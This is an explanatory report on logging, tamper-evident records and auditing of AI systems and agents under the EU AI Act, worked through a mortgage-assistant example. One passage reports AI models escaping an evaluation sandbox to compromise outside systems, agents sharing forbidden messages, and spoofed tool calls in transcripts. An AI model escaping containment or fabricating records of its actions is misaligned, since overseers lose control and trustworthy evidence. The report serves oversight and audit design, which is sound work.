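An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Its final output can be a poor guide to what went wrong, because an error at the third step may only become visible at the fortieth. Logs often omit the intermediate steps. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts assessed sample compliance documents against the EU AI Act. According to a summary of their comments by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main weakness under the Act's logging article was a frequent failure to log intermediate decisions.

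An agent's log therefore needs an entry for every tool call, showing what the agent sent and received. Kainan and Hershman would also keep the prompts, the replies and the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. They argue that a reviewer can question a human engineer months after a change but cannot question an agent once its session has ended. They also want each session's record linked to the outcome it affected, such as a change to a program or a customer's support case, because they consider a transcript without that link "only a pile of logs".

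When one agent starts another, the second agent's log has to identify the session that launched it. The system should also log the messages between agents. In the system that Guda and colleagues describe, one agent fetched documents, another drew conclusions from them and a third combined the results. To work out which document had influenced which decision, the team had to treat the messages between agents as the main unit of evidence, ahead of the calls to each model.

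Agents may also make the record unreliable. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review that found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages they should not have shared, and spoofed tool calls in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. An agent's transcript is therefore weak evidence that it used a tool. The tool, or software between the agent and the tool, should make a separate record in a place the agent can't reach.

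Often no single organisation has the whole record. In the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make auditability one of ten principles for managing agents. They find that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and they consider good practice for supply chains and groups of agents an open research problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies a similar gap in data protection, where companies have no shared mechanism for combining evidence from work that involves several of them.

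The mortgage case is a simple example of this problem. The bank has the prompt and the conversation, but perhaps only the model's provider knows exactly which base model answered. If both companies log the same request number, an investigator can match their records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies unwilling to share raw logs could exchange signed references to them, along with a few harmless details such as model versions and hashes. The bank would need to require this in its contract, because a provider has little reason to volunteer records once a dispute has begun.

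### Recording human oversight

A log of every system event can still miss serious failures. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many such failures arise between people and systems, for example when nobody is sure who is in charge or when a reviewer could intervene but doesn't. Ordinary logs record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors but not these interactions, an omission the paper calls the interaction-trace gap.

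Its proposed log would record when authority passes between a person and the system, each checkpoint for human oversight, attempts to repair a misunderstanding, and who was responsible for the final decision. It would also compare the system's declared role with its observed one. This would have helped the mortgage bank, whose assistant was supposed to explain products but had begun to recommend them. A weekly count of such mismatches might have exposed version 14 before any customer complained.

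An "observed role", unlike a timestamp, is a judgement. A person or another model has to read the conversation and decide whether "you may want to look at the tracker" counts as a recommendation, and a log that presents this decision as fact could mislead a court. The paper illustrates its scheme with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. These examples clarify the scheme, but they don't show how reliably a company could fill in the fields.

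Human review is hard to log well. In another scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a hospital assistant drafts notes that clinicians are supposed to check, and investigators need to know how often clinicians accepted a draft with minimal edits. A log that records only "approved" doesn't show this. If it also records the edits and how long the draft was open, investigators can see, for example, that someone approved a two-page note after four seconds. A single short time doesn't prove carelessness, because the clinician may have read the draft elsewhere, but a pattern of short times would be hard to explain away.

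Logging which reviewer took each action amounts to monitoring staff. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose new logging tool let developers trace its AI's actions to a customer organisation but not to an individual reviewer. To identify reviewers, the company would have had to change its login and logging systems, which might have conflicted with data privacy. One compromise is to log a code for each reviewer and keep the list of names separately, for use only in an investigation.

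### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act has one rule about what a high-risk system must be able to log and two about how long companies must keep the results. Article 12, which the European Commission reproduces in full, requires the system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The logging must help people to do three things:

- identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
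- monitor the system after it reaches the market, which is the provider's job
- monitor it in operation, which is the job of the deployer, the organisation that uses it

The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider must work out which events serve the three purposes.

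How much this demands is open to dispute. The ICML paper calls ordinary system logs "conformance-insufficient" where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) reads Article 12 more narrowly and finds a firmer basis in Article 14, which requires effective human oversight. On that view, a bare log may meet part of the recording duty but be useless as evidence of oversight, because it doesn't show what kind of event each entry represents or how the entries relate. The narrower reading fits the text better, because Article 12 requires a record of who verified a result only for biometric systems. There would be little reason to specify that if the article already required it of every system.

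activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers in paragraph 6. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control, so the mortgage bank would not have to keep records that only its model provider holds. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can set a different period. Financial institutions that already have governance duties under EU financial services law must keep the logs with the records that law requires, so the bank would have to check that law for its retention period.

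These duties might not apply to the mortgage assistant. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing a person's creditworthiness. The assistant estimates affordability, but loan officers make the lending decisions, so the bank could argue that the assistant falls outside the list.

The duties are also not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

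Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A provider that relies on this exemption will need a good configuration history, since it may have to show that the design has not changed significantly.

Other laws can require more than Article 12. US credit law, for example, requires a lender that rejects an applicant to state the specific reasons it actually relied on. Guda and colleagues found that none of the agent frameworks in their deployment produced a record good enough to meet this requirement without extra software.

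### Two unfinished standards

Companies will look to technical standards for the detail that Article 12 omits. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, as providing common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, is closer to the Act. According to VDE, a German engineering association, its topics include using risk management to choose which events to log, logging to support monitoring by providers and deployers, and special provisions for remote biometric identification.

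Neither standard was final in the summer of 2026. Voting on the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) closed in February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that it had become a final draft by June. The European text was at the earlier enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the Serbian standards body ISS, dates that enquiry from 28 May to 27 July. A list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité shows the logging standard as still under development and a related standard on quality management as published.

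Publication alone will not give companies legal protection. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed the standard against the Act and submitted it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then start by assuming that a company following the standard complies. Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one maps it to the Act. A company that followed only ISO/IEC 24970 would therefore not be presumed to comply, even though its logs would be sensible.

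### How long to keep logs, and in how much detail

Six months is short compared with other retention periods for AI records. California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years. The EU AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years. An investigator who arrives in the third year may therefore find a full account of how the provider meant the system to behave but no record of what it did.

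Regulators can also take action long after the logs have been deleted. The 2026 regulation gives the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises some systems built on general-purpose models, five years from an infringement to impose a fine. The office can order a company to retain data, but that won't recover data the company has already deleted. In the mortgage case, a bank that kept logs for only six months would delete the entry for 10 March in September. The customer might not notice that the mortgage was unsuitable until the payments rose, possibly years later.

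Storage costs rarely justify deleting text logs early. If the assistant has 50,000 conversations a day at 20 kilobytes each, it produces 1 gigabyte of logs a day. Six months of logs come to about 183 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, and four years to about 1.5 terabytes. Agents can produce much more. If each task left 2 megabytes of tool results and reasoning, the same number of tasks would produce 100 gigabytes a day, or about 18 terabytes in six months. Even then, much of the expense is in searching the logs, controlling access to them and removing data they should not contain.

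Privacy is a stronger reason for restraint. People tell a mortgage assistant about their debts, illnesses and divorces, and EU data protection law does not let a company keep such details longer than it needs them. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for retention schedules, but keeping logs longer needs its own justification. Security is another reason, because a complete archive of conversations attracts thieves. The entry for 10 March also gives the score at which the advice filter blocks a reply, which would help anyone trying to get past it.

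Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging as little personal content as possible and preferring data about an event to its raw text. By default, their software stores hashes of each request and reply. Hashes can confirm that a surviving copy of a conversation is exact, but nobody can reconstruct the words from them. This would be a serious loss for the mortgage customer, whose dispute is about what the assistant said.

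The bank would do better to separate the two. It could keep the identifiers, versions, filter decisions and approvals for several years, since they reveal little about the customer, and hold the full text in a restricted store that logs everyone who opens it. The text should stay there for as long as a customer can realistically complain about the advice, with passwords and irrelevant personal details removed at the start. Shorter periods are reasonable for a system that gives branch opening hours, because a wrong answer does little harm and customers discover it the same day.

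## Making changes to a log detectable

A bank that keeps its records for years could alter them at any point in that time. Ordinary logs are text files or database rows, and anyone with administrator rights can edit them without leaving a trace. The last field in the entry for 10 March holds the hash of the previous entry, which is meant to expose such edits.

### A chain of four entries

The usual hash function for logs is SHA-256, whose fingerprints take 64 characters to write out, however long the data. Nobody has published a practical way to find two different texts with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry itself joined to the hash of the entry before it:

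*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1) ‖ entry *i*)

*H* is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and *h*(*i*) is the hash stored with entry *i*. The first entry has no predecessor, so it needs an agreed starting value. The open-source library by Ojewale and colleagues uses the word "GENESIS".

The table shows the mortgage case as a log of just four entries. The hashes are fictional and only four characters long.

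| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February: approval of the design, with prompt version 13 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 5 February: version 13 goes live | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | 3 March: emergency change 303 puts version 14 live | b904 | 2fd8 |
| 4 | 10 March: conversation 55102, on version 14 | 2fd8 | e65a |

To check the log, a verifier starts from "GENESIS", recomputes every hash in order and compares the results with the stored ones.

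Suppose an engineer deletes entry 3. The verifier computes the expected hash, b904, for entry 2, but the next entry lists 2fd8 as the hash of its predecessor, and no surviving entry has that hash. The verifier can tell that something between 5 February and 10 March is missing, but not what it contained.

Now suppose the engineer leaves entry 3 in place but changes its date to 10 February, so that version 14 seems to have run for a month without trouble. The verifier hashes b904 together with the altered text and gets 91c3, which doesn't match the stored 2fd8. If the engineer also replaces the stored hash with 91c3, the mismatch moves to entry 4, which still refers to 2fd8. To hide the change, the engineer would have to recompute every later entry.

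Entry 4 is easier to tamper with undetected because no entry follows it. If someone deletes it, the remaining three entries still verify. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this on a recorder for AI agents by tampering with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The chain alone exposed every reordering, and every edit and deletion except those at the last entry. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying a chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but a chain alone cannot confirm that nobody has truncated it.

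The verifier also has to hash the same bytes as the logging software. If the logging software writes a filter score as 0.7 and the verifier writes it as 0.70, a genuine log will fail the check, so a good log format specifies the order of the fields and how to write numbers.

A chain can cover a model's training as well as its use. *AuditableLLM* (2025) describes a system that adds an entry each time a company updates a model, either to fine-tune it or to remove the influence of data that someone has asked the company to delete. The entry describes the update and records the time and a hash of the change in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An auditor who has the successive versions of the model can recompute the hashes and check that the logged updates produced the model. This would let the mortgage bank connect its fine-tuned version 6 to a particular series of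 training steps.

In 60 trials of deletion, reordering and corrupted hashes on a 1,000-entry log, the checking program always found the first bad entry, in about 0.04 seconds. Logging added 3.4 milliseconds (5.7 per cent) to each training step and used about 611 bytes of storage per entry. Accuracy hardly changed. The experiment trained only a small add-on to a small model. Hashing took up nearly all of the extra time, so logging would probably add more time to each step for a company that updated every parameter of a large model.

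*AuditableLLM* assumes that a company runs the logging software properly and tampers with the results only afterwards. Its method is not designed to stop a company from training a model in private and then writing a complete false history to match.

### When the keeper can rewrite the whole chain

A bare chain contains no secret, so whoever controls the log can rebuild the chain. The bank could delete entry 3, recompute entry 4 from b904 and hand over three entries that pass every check. Rebuilding a chain takes roughly as much hashing as checking one, so a million entries would take about 40 seconds at the speed *AuditableLLM* measured.

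Haber and Stornetta (1991), who invented the method, saw this problem. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, they wanted a service that could certify a document's date without anyone having to trust the service. Each certificate included details of the one before it, and customers kept their own certificates. To back-date a document, the service would have had to change certificates that customers already held. It could still cheat, but only by faking a whole chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. A company that chains its own log and keeps all of it lacks this protection, because nobody outside the company holds any part of the chain.

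**Signatures** require a private key, which the signer keeps secret. The signer uses it to compute a signature from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the bank's log server signs each entry, an intruder without the key can't forge one, and the bank will struggle to deny later that the log is its own. But the bank can still delete entry 3 and sign the new version. Signatures help more when different people have different keys. If only the risk officer has the key for signing approvals, nobody in engineering can forge an approval for version 14.

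**Separately held keys** protect old entries even after an intruder has captured the server. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, designed a log for this situation. Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps:

1. The server and a trusted machine elsewhere share a starting key.
2. The server adds an entry to the hash chain and uses the current key to compute an authentication code for it.
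3. The server hashes the current key to get the next one, then erases the current key.

An intruder who takes over the server on 11 March finds only the key for the next entry and can't use it to work out the key for 3 March, because hashing can't be reversed. The intruder can delete the 3 March entry but can't write a convincing replacement, and the trusted machine will detect the tampering the next time it checks the log. This doesn't protect entries that the server writes after the break-in.

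Whoever runs the trusted machine can recompute every key, so the machine should not belong to anyone with a motive to alter the log. Outsiders also cannot check the codes without it. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that this makes such schemes unsuitable for public audits, and that signatures, which the public can check, take much more computing.

No cryptographic method can physically prevent someone from deleting a log. Schneier and Kelsey note that preventing deletion requires a medium that a computer can only add to, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through a laboratory's computers in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

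**Anchoring** can reveal whether a bank has rewritten its own log. The bank regularly lodges its latest hash with someone outside its control. Each hash depends on everything before it, so the lodged hash commits the bank to the whole log up to that moment without revealing its contents. If the bank lodges e65a on the night of 10 March and removes entry 3 in April, its new chain will end in a different hash. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995. In 2018 its current hash was appearing in the *New York Times*, and nobody can recall the printed copies.

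Anchoring also exposes a keeper who maintains two logs, perhaps one for the regulator and another for the customer, each of which passes every internal check. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, checking the chain detected none of the ten such forked histories, while comparison with the anchored hashes detected all ten. Someone has to make that comparison, however. If the bank gives one hash to the regulator and a different one to its auditor, the deception goes undetected until the regulator and auditor compare their hashes.

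A newspaper, a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly) can hold the hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that recording one hash per 100 entries would cost $6,885 in fees for 100,000 entries on the main Ethereum network, but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. At one entry per second, the keeper has up to 100 seconds to rewrite recent entries before the next hash makes changes detectable. Recording a hash every ten entries cuts that to ten seconds and costs about $23 on the cheaper network.

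They consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed in advance on an outsider to trust. The mortgage bank and its regulator could easily agree on one, so a timestamping service would be enough. The service's timestamps may also carry more legal weight. *Mandato* (2026) notes that EU law presumes the integrity of data with a qualified timestamp, which is one issued by an officially approved provider.

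### Proving one entry without showing the rest

To check entry 3 against an anchored hash, a verifier needs the data for every later entry up to the anchor. In a real log, those entries might include thousands of other customers' conversations.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry separately, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash, the root, remains. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates this with four records, which suits the mortgage example. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the bank supplies entry 3, the hash of entry 4, and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The verifier hashes entry 3, joins the result to the hash of entry 4 and hashes the pair. The verifier then joins that hash to the combined hash of entries 1 and 2 and hashes once more. The result should match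 the root that the bank lodged outside the bank.

That proof needed two supplied hashes. Each doubling of the log adds one more, so a million entries need about 20 (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach report that proving one event belonged to a log of 80 million could take 800 megabytes of data with a chain but took 3 kilobytes with their tree. Their design can also prove that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. They stress that auditors must keep asking for such proofs, because tampering goes undetected if nobody checks the log.

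The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Anyone with a log's signed timestamp for a certificate can demand proof that the certificate is in the log. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), published by the IETF, the internet standards body, treats failure to supply this proof as evidence that the log is not operating correctly. *Right to History* (2026) applies the same structure to the actions of AI agents.

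A sealed log can still allow personal data to be deleted. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes software that clears the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps the rows and their hashes, so the chain still verifies. The bank could therefore delete the text of a conversation on schedule and keep proof that the entry existed. But a hash alone doesn't hide a short value well, because anyone could hash every plausible income until one matched. The bank can prevent this by combining the value with a random number before hashing, then deleting that number along with the text.

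### The moment before a record is safe

Sealing protects an entry only after it has been saved to durable storage. Software often passes a new entry to the operating system, which holds it in memory for a moment before writing it to disk. If the power fails before then, the bank has no record of an answer the assistant has already given the customer.

Beshane (2026) points out in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that a system that replies before it has saved anything can't guarantee that the evidence will survive a crash, even with a queue or cryptographic proof. Beshane's prototype checks each request against a written rule, records the decision and returns a signed receipt showing whether the record had reached durable storage. If a write fails, the program stops, because continuing would leave a gap in the sequence numbers that a later reader couldn't tell from a deletion.

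With four processes running at once on prompts of about 2,000 characters, the median time to check the rule alone was about 1 microsecond. Creating and signing a record without waiting for it to be written to disk raised the median to 141.9 microseconds, at 27,193 requests a second. Waiting for each write raised the median to about 16 milliseconds and cut the rate to about 242 requests a second. Adding processes did not raise that rate because records had to join the log one at a time to keep their order. Grouping 100,000 saved records into a signed Merkle tree took 97 milliseconds.

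An assistant with 50,000 conversations a day and six replies in each averages fewer than four replies a second. At that rate, the bank could save each record to disk before sending the reply, and customers would not notice the 16-millisecond delay. A busier service might save records in groups and hold back the replies until their group was on disk. Beshane tested only one simple rule on one computer. The guarantee also depends on the disk having saved everything it reports as saved.

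The receipt may be more useful than the speed. If the customer's app had kept a receipt from 10 March, the customer could challenge the bank to produce the matching entry, and the bank could not plausibly deny that the entry had existed.

| System | What it records | Measured cost per record |
|---|---|---|
| *AuditableLLM* | Each training update | 3.4 milliseconds, 611 bytes |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Each action by an agent, with chain, tree and anchoring | 48 microseconds (median), 512 bytes |
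| Beshane, without waiting for the disk | Each rule decision | 142 microseconds (median) |
| Beshane, waiting for the disk | Each rule decision | 16 milliseconds (median) |
| Ojewale and colleagues | Events and approvals from training to monitoring | None published |

These figures come from different machines and tasks, so only their rough size is comparable. Ojewale and colleagues call their library's overhead modest but report no measurements. The other results make that claim plausible, because the library does the same kind of hashing. Its prototype makes signatures and anchoring optional, and without them it does not stop whoever keeps the log from rewriting the chain.

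### What a sealed log leaves open

An anchored chain shows that an entry has not changed since the bank sealed it, but not that the entry was true. If the engineer who released version 14 had typed "approved by phone", the chain would have preserved the claim whether or not anyone had made the call. It would also have sealed the spoofed tool calls in the Hugging Face transcripts along with the genuine ones. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces an email in which Kelsey acknowledged that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

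An outside timestamp has a similar limit. Haber and Stornetta regard it only as evidence that nobody has back-dated a document, since the author may have written it long before the stamp. If the bank waited until April to write up its reasons for the emergency change, a timestamp would stop it from presenting them as a note made on 3 March. But the bank could write two contradictory notes on 3 March, have both stamped and later produce whichever suited it. Requiring the bank to enter every stamped record in a single anchored log makes this harder, because the log would contain both notes.

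Sealing a log also doesn't prove that every event was recorded in it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the log contains everything that happened. In the other, the company did one more thing and never recorded it. The company's records are identical in both, so a verifier who sees only those records must reach the same verdict in both, and "complete" would be wrong in the second. Signatures and anchored hashes don't help, because they cover only what the company submitted. *Mandato* therefore overstates what is possible when it claims that an auditor can verify the completeness of its log without trusting the operator, unless "completeness" covers only the entries that reached the log.

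Zhao's remedy is a second record kept by someone else. In one of Zhao's invented examples, a firm's signed and chained log passes verification and shows that its AI agent sent three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues with 28 planted omissions and false entries. A chain over the log that the agent's software kept about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The test was small, but its result for omissions matches what the proof predicts.

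For the mortgage assistant, the second record could be the model provider's request log or the product catalogue's look-up log. Neither would cover everything, because the assistant can give bad advice without consulting the catalogue. A second record also takes staff time to reconcile with the first and creates another store of customer data. Zhao would limit it to the fields needed for the check.

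Trusted hardware reduces the need to assume that the logging software is running as claimed. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement identifying its exact code. If every request to the assistant passed through a gateway running in such an area, a verifier could compare the gateway's signed statement with a published version of the code. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that the verifier would then no longer have to trust the operator to keep the recorder on. They have not built this, and they warn that an attacker might still steal the signing key or find a way around the protected area.

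The processing overhead may be small. *Right to History* cites an earlier design that built an append-only memory into trusted components with an overhead of about 4 per cent. The larger burden would probably be organisational, because the bank would have to let outsiders inspect the gateway's code, and inspect it again after every update.

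## What auditors ask for and how they test it

The mortgage bank could have found the problem with version 14 within days from its records, but nobody compared them with the bank's own rules. An auditor takes a stated requirement, looks for evidence that the company met it, and reports the cases where it did not.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides checks on AI systems into controls and tests. Controls cover process, such as whether the company has governance, documentation and safeguards in place, and tests measure how the system behaves. A records audit deals mostly with controls, but the auditor will also want to see test results.

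### Fixing the scope

Suppose the bank brings in an auditor in April. Before requesting anything, the auditor agrees in writing which system and period the audit covers and which standard it applies. These might be the mortgage assistant, the two months from 1 February, and the bank's own rule that every new prompt needs approval before release. The audit could instead apply a law, a contract or a technical standard, and the same facts might satisfy one and breach another.

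Auditors need a standard that records could show was broken, which rules out aspirational text such as "we deploy AI responsibly". To make the EU AI Act specific enough to check, Buscemi and colleagues group its duties under eleven requirements, split each into smaller parts and add ways to verify compliance. They accept that others could split the duties differently, so an audit report should include the list of requirements the auditor used.

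The easiest way for a company to get a flattering report is to narrow the audit's scope. If the bank confined the April audit to approved changes, for example, version 14 would fall outside it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would let auditors set their own criteria and adjust the scope when problems emerge.

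### The request list

Some of what auditors usually request predates today's language models. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, drew on aerospace, medicine and finance to design an audit that a company's own staff would complete before launch. Its five stages were scoping, mapping the people and processes involved, collecting documents, testing, and reflection. The auditors would gather the documents into a "design history file", an idea from medical device regulation.

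The list is longer for AI agents because they act through tools. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) bases its list of what investigators need on the ways an agent can fail. The cause may lie in how developers built the agent, in its circumstances (an ambiguous task, a broken tool, a malicious web page), or in a mistake the agent made despite having good information. To tell these causes apart, the paper calls for three categories of evidence: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. The table adds governance records as a fourth.

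| Category | What to request | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The release policy, and the software's list of who is able to release | Whether anything enforces the policy |
| Governance | Change requests, approvals, waivers, refusals and objections | Who decided what, and in what order |
| Governance | Risk assessments, with earlier drafts | Which harms staff foresaw, and when |
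| System | Prompts, model versions, training and feedback data, and the code that connects the model to users and tools | Whether the product matches the design |
| System | Results of stress tests and simulated attacks, with the version tested | Whether the tests covered what went live |
| System | A working copy of the version in question | Whether the behaviour recurs |
| Activity logs | The full list of releases, exported from the deployment software | Whether the other lists are complete |
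| Activity logs | Inputs, outputs, tool calls and reasoning traces for cases that the auditor picks | What happened in each case |
| Activity logs | Logging settings and the retention schedule | Why an entry might be missing |
| Tools | Each tool's version, permissions and outages | Whether the system had the access it needed, or too much |

Auditors tend to forget the last row of the table. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-support agent that usually looks up a customer's order history but gives generic advice when a usage limit blocks the look-up. An auditor who saw only the conversation would probably blame the model.

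The methods that Buscemi and colleagues list can help auditors check whether a request balances tests and controls. Five of the seven methods for robustness are tests, while all seven for human oversight are controls, including confirmation that an operator can take over the system at any time. Asking an operator to take over and watching what happens is a better way to confirm this than reading a manual.

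For the same reason, the auditor should watch someone export the release list instead of accepting a spreadsheet the company prepared. Watching the export does not show that the underlying log is genuine, which is a separate forensic question.

### Interviewing the people who run the process

Interviews work best after the auditor has read the first batch of documents and knows what is supposed to happen. The people to interview are those who do the work: the engineer who releases prompts, the person who approves them, and whoever gets called when the assistant behaves wrongly at night. Saying "Show me the last emergency change" works better than asking "Do you follow the policy?" because the engineer has to open the real system.

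At the bank, the auditor would ask who could deploy a prompt on their own. If six engineers could, compliance would depend on all six remembering the rule. People misremember dates and wording, so interviews are poor evidence of either. But an interview may be the only way to learn that managers give approvals in a chat channel that isn't on any list.

### Tracing in both directions

The auditor then follows individual items through the records, much as a financial auditor follows invoices into the accounts and payments back to invoices.

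To trace forwards, an auditor picks a change request, finds its approval, and checks that the version the approver saw is the one that went live. This catches decisions that nobody carried out or that someone altered before release. If the bank had approved a stricter advice filter in February but no engineer had switched it on, the auditor would find an approval with no matching release.

To catch changes that ran without approval, an auditor has to work backwards from what the system did. The log entry for the reply of 10 March lists version 14 of the prompt and a hash of its text. The auditor recomputes the hash from the stored prompt to confirm that the text is the same, then finds the release in the configuration history and traces it to emergency change 303. The latest approval, dated 1 February, covered version 13. Version 14 had no approval, so an auditor who started from the approvals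 would have missed it.

An auditor who only works backwards from outputs would miss a safeguard, such as a filter, that nobody switched on, because it would leave no trace in those outputs. The auditor therefore needs to work forwards as well.

The list the auditor starts from also matters. Change 303 had a ticket, but if an engineer edited a prompt directly on the server, there would be no ticket to pick, and the auditor would have to start from the deployment software's release history. If the engineer had bypassed the deployment software too, the only sign might be a log entry whose prompt hash matches no stored version.

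### Sampling and reporting exceptions

Most companies make too many changes for an auditor to trace every one, so the auditor tests a sample. The rarer the failure the auditor needs to catch, the larger the sample has to be. The auditor, not the company, should always choose the items. Emergency changes and waivers are usually few and risky enough to justify checking all of them, along with a random sample of routine changes.

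The auditor should count the releases in both the deployment software and the ticket system before sampling. If the counts are 41 and 38, at least three releases have no ticket, and the auditor can record those as findings before tracing any individual release.

An exception is a case that did not meet the standard. The report should give the rule, the evidence, the number of items examined and the company's reply, rather than a general statement such as "Change management needs strengthening", which would hide these details. For version 14, the report would state that the bank's policy requires approval before release, that the auditor found no approval from before or after 3 March, and that the prompt was still in use with customers on 10 March.

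Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. They also want findings to come with explicit assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. An auditor who examined the mortgage assistant on 28 February would have found an approved design and an approved prompt, but three days later those findings would no longer have described the assistant that customers were using.

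### Warning signs

Some patterns justify a closer look, although each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Worse explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals dated after release | The approver agreed by phone and did the paperwork later | Nobody asked until an incident or an audit was coming | Look for a message from before the release, and for a cluster of approvals just before the audit |
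| Identical risk assessments for different systems | The systems share a component, and staff reused a sound analysis | Someone copied a form to get through the release procedure | Look for a risk that only one system has, such as unsuitable mortgages |
| Missing version numbers | An old template had no field for them | Staff tested or approved something other than what went live | Match dates and hashes to the configuration history |
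| No recorded objections | The changes were minor, or colleagues settled their differences before filing | Staff are afraid to object in writing, or the form has no space for it | Ask for a change that someone stopped, and search messages |
| Documents that match the regulation's wording, but no running system | The company is preparing for a duty that has not started | Someone wrote the file for display | Ask for last week's logs and watch someone carry out the procedure |

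A file may contain no objections even though staff raised them elsewhere. In the New Mexico case, the safety staff's objections to Meta's romantic chatbots appeared in emails and messages, so an auditor who read only the approved standards could have concluded that everyone agreed.

Documentation that repeats the regulation's wording is a problem because it contains no facts about the company. A company can write that "the system technically allows for the automatic recording of events" whether or not it has a good logging system. A procedure that people actually follow usually leaves untidy records, such as a rejected request or a form that had to be corrected.

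### What happened in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to make companies commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must obtain an independent audit every year, post it publicly and notify candidates.

*Null Compliance* objects to the name "bias audit" because the auditors measure only disparate impact by race and gender, meaning differences in a tool's results between those groups. They do not have to trace changes or read approvals. Experience with the law is therefore better evidence of what happens when a government requires audits than of how well a records audit works.

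Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study in which students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. Researchers checked the results and invited the employers to correct them. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, the study found 14 audit reports (5 per cent) and 12 notices (4 per cent).

Not all of the 95 per cent necessarily broke the law, since some may not use such tools at all. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes NYC’s AI Bias Audit Law* explains that the law applies only when a tool plays the predominant role in a decision, so an employer whose managers play that role can properly treat itself as exempt. A job applicant can't tell from an employer's website whether it is exempt or ignoring the law. Finding out would require internal records of the tool's scores and of how often managers departed from them.

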